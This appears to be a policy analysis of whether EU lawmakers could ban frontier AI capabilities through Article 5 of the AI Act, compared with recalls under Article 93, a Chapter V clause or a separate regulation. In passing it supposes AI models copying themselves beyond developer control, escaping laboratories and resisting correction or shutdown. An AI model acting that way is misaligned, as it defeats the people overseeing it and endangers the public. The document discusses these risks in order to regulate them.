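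The maximum fine for a breach of Article 5 is more than twice the maximum for model providers, according to figures in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. The difference in what triggers the fine may matter more. A company that met all its duties but still released a dangerous model could comply with a recall and pay no fine. It would lose the income from that model, which might hurt more than a fine, but it would risk less by releasing the model than it would under an Article 5 ban, where the release itself could also be fined.

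The two approaches also differ in who decides. Parliament and the Council approved Article 93, but they do not vote on how the Commission uses it. That is reasonable for a technical judgement about one product's safeguards, but harder to defend for a decision that nobody in the EU may sell a certain kind of AI, however useful or well protected. Under the Court's case law on delegation, lawmakers must make political choices like that themselves.

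Article 93 also leaves the Commission free to do nothing. Uuk, citing a Financial Times report, notes that the EU wants a global agreement on AI and hopes to work with the US Congress on it. This may make the Commission reluctant to order an American company's main product off the market. Authorities can also be slow to enforce Article 5, but they cannot decide that a prohibited practice is acceptable.

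### Whether a capability ban would add anything

Opponents of a capability ban can argue that Article 93 already achieves the same result for any dangerous model on the EU market. If the Commission said it would seek the withdrawal of every model with a given capability, such as carrying out cyberattacks without human help, companies would probably stop offering such models. The Commission could drop this policy when safeguards improved, whereas lawmakers would have to pass another law to lift a ban. Enforcing a ban would also require the same evaluators, so the EU might gain more by hiring them first.

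The Commission's test for new prohibitions supports this view. In its first annual review, the Commission required that a new prohibition address a gap in other EU legislation, and it set aside a proposal on malware because existing law seemed sufficient. It could dismiss a capability ban even more easily, because Chapter V of the same Act covers cyberattacks and loss of control.

Supporters of a ban can answer that a policy of withdrawing every model with a certain ability would be vulnerable to legal challenge. Under Article 93, the Commission has to judge what is necessary and appropriate in a given case. If it refused to consider a provider's safeguards, a court could find that it had made a political choice it had no power to make. The Commission could also abandon the policy at any time, so companies and the public could not rely on it.

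The best argument for a ban concerns irreversible harm. Article 93 works well when a model's dangers emerge gradually and its provider can still switch it off, but badly once people have downloaded the model or it has copied itself to computers outside its developer's control. The Commission could act before release through interim measures, but it would have to know about the model in time and find signs that the provider had broken the Act. A ban would require the developer to check the model before releasing it, so it would not depend on the AI Office noticing the danger first.

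A ban would also help cautious companies, because their competitors would face the same rule, at least in the EU. Under the Code, a developer that withholds a model it considers too dangerous has no assurance that its competitors will do the same.

Other weaknesses of Article 93 do not by themselves justify a ban in Article 5. The market measures it lists cannot stop a company from training a model or using it internally, but a prohibition drafted like the existing ones would not cover training either. If the courts rule that the Act does not apply to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, lawmakers would have to change the exclusion for testing before either a recall power or a ban could apply to an escape from a laboratory.

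## Could this pathway carry a ban on frontier capabilities?

Parliament and the Council could lawfully ban the release or use of AI systems with certain dangerous capabilities. It is much less certain that they would agree on such a ban in time, or that it would protect Europeans from models that companies build and run elsewhere. The argument that the amendment procedure for Article 5 could carry such a ban has five premises:

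1. Parliament and the Council may add any prohibition that the Treaties allow.
2. The annual review can detect the need for one.
3. A majority could form in both institutions.
4. Lawmakers could act before the technology overtakes them.
5. The ban would bind developers outside Europe.

The argument can do without the second premise, because lawmakers added the 2026 prohibitions without waiting for the review. It needs the other four.

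### What the Treaties allow

The AI Act does not limit what lawmakers may add to it. They can disregard the Commission's criteria for new prohibitions and change the exclusions for research and testing in the same law. The Treaties and the Charter do constrain lawmakers. A ban on release or use has a fairly secure basis in the EU's power over the internal market, but a ban on training may not.

A developer could still challenge a ban on release as disproportionate, since EU law may not restrict business more than its aim requires. The developer could argue that decisions on individual models under Article 93 achieve the same aim while restricting business less, because they leave well-protected models on sale.

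EU courts usually give lawmakers wide discretion over complex scientific questions. In 1998 the Council banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers mixed into animal feed, because resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people. Its manufacturer, Pfizer, sued. In Case T-13/99 (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban even though scientists still disagreed about the danger. It held that EU institutions may act before research has fully established a risk, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. They must first assess the science as thoroughly as the circumstances allow.

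A ban on systems that break into computer networks without human help could meet that standard, because lawmakers could cite test results and real incidents. To ban superintelligence, they would have to rely on expert warnings and early signs, such as AI speeding up AI research. A court might accept that evidence, but the developer could more easily call it conjecture.

The duty to assess the science also makes it riskier to add a frontier ban to a proposal about something else, as lawmakers did with the ban on nudifier apps in 2026. No one seriously doubted that those apps cause harm. If MEPs added a frontier ban this way without first studying the evidence, its opponents would have an argument against it in court.

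That shortcut also requires an open proposal to amend the Act, and there has been none since the Digital Omnibus became law in July. The first premise is therefore right about what Parliament and the Council may do, but the Commission decides when they can do it.

### Whether the annual review would detect the need

The first review was badly suited to dangers of this kind, because the European Commission excluded hypothetical incidents. Relying on actual incidents works for a practice that hurts people one at a time, but evidence of a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it. The Commission also requires a gap in other EU law, which is hard to show when Chapter V already covers some of the same dangers.

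The requirement of harm to EU values or Charter rights is easier to meet than it looks. Article 2 of the Charter protects the right to life, which has the same meaning there as in the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated this right after a methane explosion at a rubbish tip killed 39 people living nearby. An expert report had warned the authorities of the danger, but they had not acted on it. The right to life therefore includes a duty to prevent foreseeable disasters, especially from dangerous industrial activities.

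On that reading, a system that could help someone start an epidemic threatens a Charter right before anyone has died. Recital 28 also names democracy and the rule of law, and a system that nobody could correct or shut down might threaten both.

This reading has two limits. The Commission requires a practice to be especially "harmful and abusive", and "abusive" fits a person who mistreats others better than a company that loses control of an experiment. The Charter also gives the EU no new powers, so the right to life can help justify a ban but cannot be the legal basis for banning training.

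The first review stopped counting incidents in May 2025, so the next one can also include the later incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had previously only been forecast. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on "capabilities, incidents and AI R&D automation". Two days later, the AI Board heard a similar overview of the technology, and member states compared their experience with prohibited practices. The bodies that advise the Commission are therefore already following frontier models.

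The review still lacks a rule for when a laboratory finding counts as evidence. The Commission could add one, since it devised the present criteria itself. For instance, it could treat a dangerous capability as an "emerging" practice once two independent evaluators have demonstrated it. It would also have to explain why the duties in Chapter V leave a gap. One possible reason is that they let each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

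A treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, may soon give the EU a second reason to consider whether new bans are needed. In March 2026 Parliament voted by 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, to consent to the EU joining the treaty, a convention on AI and human rights, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). Article 16 of the convention requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Unlike the annual review, this duty does not end when the delegation of power in Article 97 of the AI Act ends. But it applies to uses of AI, not capabilities, and each party decides for itself whether a ban is necessary.

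### Where the Commission stands

Commission president Ursula von der Leyen warned in her State of the Union speech of 16 September 2026 that AI models could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible", according to *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026). She also told MEPs that the heads of the most advanced companies thought it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models", meaning models that help to improve themselves. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she added.

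Von der Leyen's pledge was much milder than that diagnosis. In the list of initiatives in *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the European Commission promises a meeting with the main frontier laboratories on how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", and further work with partner countries on model evaluation, verification and early warning. The AI section of the list contains no new prohibition. Von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting and named no companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*).

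Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to Uuk's summary of Financial Times reporting. She argues that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

Neither position rules out a ban, but supporting a slowdown that companies organise themselves falls far short of proposing a law that would forbid them to sell a model.

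### Where Parliament and the member states stand

MEPs gave von der Leyen's plan a mixed response. Sceptics noted that most leading developers are based outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

The divisions were clearer on 22 October, when Parliament debated how to govern AI internationally. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, found broad support for cooperation, including with the United States and China, but disagreement about rules at home:

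- Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, called for "a strategic AI restraint treaty" like those on arms control. He wanted binding rules that included both the United States and China.
- Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed international inspections modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, together with mandatory testing before AI systems reach the market.
- Michael McNamara, the Irish MEP who co-led work on the Omnibus, argued that Europe has to talk to countries it disagrees with, including China.
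- Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, rejected self-regulation and wanted a global forum of the major technological powers.
- Alexandra Geese, a German Green, objected that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post". She was referring to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose language von der Leyen had borrowed.
- Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP and McNamara's counterpart on the Omnibus, accused Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" because they wanted more regulation while European developers were falling behind.

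Three weeks later, on 12 November, Parliament adopted a resolution by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. The resolution called for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with the EU in a leading role, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). Support for an agreement is not confined to the left. The rapporteur, Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, belongs to the centre-right European People's Party, and his committee had already invited national parliaments to discuss a possible international convention in April, according to the European Parliament's *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026).

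The vote is weaker evidence of a majority for a frontier ban. The resolution received 405 votes, comfortably more than the 361 Parliament would need to formally request a law, but most of its text concerns other matters, such as AI in elections and in the EU's own institutions. It also calls to "scale up European technology", which many MEPs might consider incompatible with a ban.

Governments have said less about frontier models. Most that took part in the Commission's 2025 consultation wanted no change to Article 5, mainly because they lacked experience with it rather than because they opposed new prohibitions.

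Two earlier disputes suggest that governments would be harder to persuade than Parliament. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for the most capable models and proposed codes of conduct instead. This nearly prevented agreement on the AI Act. More recently, the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. Soares reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela told MEPs in October that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council to take this forward".

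### Where companies and campaigners stand

Amodei published his essay on 12 September, four days before von der Leyen's speech. He urged competing laboratories to improve their models more slowly, let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and ask the US government for an exemption from competition law so they could coordinate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him the same day, according to Stanciuc. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that competition already gives laboratories a reason to build safely.

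A company that wants its rivals to slow down has some reason to welcome a law that binds them too. But Amodei asked for coordination between companies, and a developer could support such coordination while opposing a ban on a product it has spent billions to build.

Digital rights groups are divided differently. Many want more prohibitions in Article 5, chiefly on surveillance and the treatment of migrants. But EDRi and its partners objected when lawmakers put the deepfake ban into a simplification law, and they would have the same reason to object if a frontier ban arrived by that route. Some groups also distrust warnings from the industry. Soares and Jahangir report that Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute was "not thrilled" to hear von der Leyen repeat Amodei's phrase. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory called it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after the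 Commission had worked with the industry to weaken digital rules.

Campaigners who focus on frontier AI come closest to asking for a ban. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Soares and Jahangir that the EU still lacks "clear red lines" and "a credible answer" for a system that no one can show to be under meaningful human control. Uuk reports that the signatories of the open letter to EU leaders mainly wanted full enforcement of the existing rules, but also asked the EU to back an international Technology Stability Board for AI, an idea from Canada.

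In the statements described here, none of these people and organisations proposed adding a limit on frontier capabilities to Article 5. They mostly proposed treaties, testing and stronger enforcement. Someone may have proposed such a limit elsewhere, but it did not visibly feature in the main debates of autumn 2026.

### Whether a majority could form

The deepfake ban was unusually easy to support. The victims of these deepfakes were real people, many of them children, and researchers had found 50 MEPs on websites associated with such material. Few politicians wanted to defend nudifier apps. Providers of general image generators could comply by improving their filters, so the ban placed a relatively small burden on them.

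By contrast, if a frontier ban worked, no one could identify the people it had saved, while its drawbacks would be immediately visible to every company or hospital that lost access to a model it relied on. A ban would also conflict with the Commission's own aim of getting European industry to adopt AI faster in health, transport, manufacturing and other fields.

The Council's voting rules make a frontier ban harder to pass, because four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law. France, Germany and Italy together have almost half the population. If they opposed a ban, as they opposed rules on AI models in 2023, they would need only one more country to block it.

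The events of 2026 provide a rough test. After Grok users began producing sexualised images in large numbers, France and Spain had draft prohibitions ready within seven weeks. More than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, the known response from Brussels is questions to the companies, speeches and calls for a treaty. The comparison is not entirely fair, because governments had an open proposal to which they could add a ban in February and have not had one since July. Still, a government could have published a draft ban and asked the Commission to take it up.

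A safeguard-dependent ban on systems that help people make biological weapons seems more likely to win a majority than a ban on a capability regardless of safeguards. It would let well-protected models stay on sale, and hardly anyone would defend the prohibited conduct. Voss's call for mandatory testing suggests that some conservatives might accept it, and governments would probably support it soon after a serious attack involving AI. A ban regardless of safeguards has much less support because it would remove products that voters and businesses use every day. Politicians who want one are now asking for it at the international level.

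### Whether lawmakers could act in time

Suppose the Commission proposed a frontier ban on 1 February 2027. If lawmakers worked as fast as they did on the Omnibus, they would publish the law in early October 2027, and the ban would apply from mid-February 2028. If they took as long as they did on the original AI Act, the ban would apply from about November 2030.

Even the faster timetable is slow compared with the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic's models kept improving at the doubled pace that METR estimated, they would improve as much in the year between proposal and application as they used to in two years.

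Delay would weaken a ban in two ways. A threshold set at the frontier when the ban was proposed might cover ordinary products by the time it applied. Lawmakers would then have to either take widely used models off the market or raise the threshold, and both choices would reduce support for the ban. In the meantime, developers might also have released models with the banned capability for download, and no later law could recall those copies.

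Supporters of a ban could partly address the first problem by defining the prohibited result, such as breaking into networks without permission, instead of a level of performance. That definition would go out of date slowly, because breaking into a network without permission will still mean the same thing in 2030. The ban could also let the Commission update the technical tests by delegated act.

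The procedure can also move much faster than it did in 2026. On 13 March 2020 the Commission proposed a law to free EU funds for the coronavirus response. Parliament approved it on 26 March and the Council adopted it on 30 March, seventeen days after the proposal. In urgent cases, the Treaties allow lawmakers to shorten the eight weeks that national parliaments normally have to review a proposal. But the coronavirus law gave governments access to money and didn't require anyone to give up a product. Lawmakers would probably act as quickly on a frontier ban only after a disaster, when it would be too late to prevent it.

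Until then, interim measures could gain some time, but not against a company that had met all its duties and still built something lawmakers wanted to prohibit.

If the Commission waited for its 2029 evaluation of the Act before proposing a ban, the ban would be unlikely to apply before 2030, even if lawmakers moved as quickly as they did on the Omnibus.

### Whether it would bind developers outside Europe

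Article 5 covers foreign providers that market their systems in the EU, and its fines are a serious threat to an American developer with many European customers. Companies sometimes apply the EU's rules to their products worldwide because maintaining two versions costs more than complying everywhere.

Developers can also keep their models out of the EU. In 2024 Meta decided not to release its new multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) there, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. A developer whose best model had a prohibited capability could comply with the ban by doing the same, or by selling a weaker version in the EU.

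That would largely work for a nudifier app, since Europeans could no longer use the service so easily, but it might change little for a frontier model. Someone outside Europe could use the full version to attack a European hospital, and an epidemic that began abroad would still spread to Europe. A European ban would make dangerous systems harder to obtain inside the EU and restrain developers based there, but it could not remove the larger danger unless the United States and China adopted similar limits.

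The American government has shown little interest in doing so. On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump rejected "globalist" control of AI and said the United States would keep racing to lead the technology (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*). A week later, the White House presented an executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). An EU ban that took an American company's main product off the market could well lead to a trade dispute.

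American policy may change. Uuk notes that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, helped by voters' concerns about AI and data centres. According to Uuk, von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with the new Congress but expected it to take time. The president will still conduct foreign policy and can veto laws.

European politicians' preference for a treaty therefore makes sense, but the EU would still need a law of its own to apply a treaty to companies, and Article 5 could be one place for it. The EU might also pass a ban first, which would give negotiators a tested text. That ban would have modest influence, because a region with few frontier developers has little to offer in return for restraint by others, and von der Leyen herself accepts that Europe need not develop the frontier technology. The EU would also need enough expertise to judge other countries'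 models. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface warned Soares and Jahangir that the ability to evaluate AI systems builds up with experience at the frontier.

### Three legislative routes

Lawmakers could limit frontier capabilities by amending Article 5, adding a clause to Chapter V, which already regulates the most capable models, or passing a separate regulation. All three routes require a Commission proposal and the agreement of Parliament and the Council.

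| | Safeguard-dependent ban in Article 5 | New clause in Chapter V | Separate regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | Specific dangerous outputs, such as help with biological weapons | Release of general-purpose models whose risks remain too high | Training, possession or superintelligence |
| Covers | AI systems, including specialised ones | General-purpose models, whether or not they are part of a system | Whatever lawmakers specify |
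| Enforced by | National authorities, or the AI Office for most systems built on a company's own model | The AI Office | An existing or new authority |
| Maximum fine for a large company | EUR 35 million or 7% of turnover | EUR 15 million or 3% of turnover, unless lawmakers raise it | Open |
| Main weakness | Fits poorly where no user asks for the harm | Leaves out specialised models | Slowest to prepare and easiest to abandon |

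A safeguard-dependent ban in Article 5 would be the quickest to draft, because lawmakers could reuse most of the 2026 wording. Companies and authorities will also have learned by then how regulators interpret "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. This ban would be the best route for specialised programs, which fall outside Chapter V, but it would cover bare models only if lawmakers added models to the entry.

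A clause in Chapter V could be broader. It might read:

> A provider shall not place on the market a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk unless an independent evaluation has shown that the remaining risk is within the limits set out in an annex.

This illustrative rule would replace the limits that companies now write for themselves under the Code of Practice with public ones. It would also shift the burden of proof from the Commission, which under Article 93 has to show why a model should leave the market, to the provider, which would have to show why its model should enter. That is close to the testing Voss wants. It would also address Uuk's point about systems that no one can show to be under control, because providers could not release them.

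The clause has its own difficulties. Evaluators can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, so a strict test might keep nearly every frontier model off the market, while a lenient one might let a dangerous model through. Lawmakers would probably have to set the limits themselves. The AI Office, or evaluators it trusted, would need enough staff to assess models before release without delaying releases for months. A company that used a model only internally could dispute whether the clause applied.

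Chapter V is still the more natural place for a clause on models that companies intend to sell. Its rules already concern what a model can do, and the AI Office already has access to models and their documentation. The clause would only add a consequence to assessments providers must already make. Opponents would also find it harder to call the clause a ban on a technology, because a provider that improved its safeguards could try again to sell the model.

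A separate regulation would give lawmakers the most freedom. They could cover training runs from the start, place duties on the data centres that host them, and choose a suitable treaty basis. The Commission has already chosen a separate law for another AI-related subject. The EU Kids Act, which von der Leyen announced in the same September speech, is expected to cover AI chatbots as well as social media and games, according to Soares and Jahangir.

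That freedom would come with a slower start. The Commission would have to define the technology, study the effects and justify a new set of powers, and it could not count on the urgency that helped the Omnibus. A free-standing proposal is also easier to drop. When the Council resisted the liability directive, the Commission could withdraw it without losing anything else, whereas a clause in a larger amending law benefits from governments wanting the rest of that law. A separate regulation would become much more realistic if governments first signed a treaty, because the EU would then be carrying out a commitment its members had already accepted.
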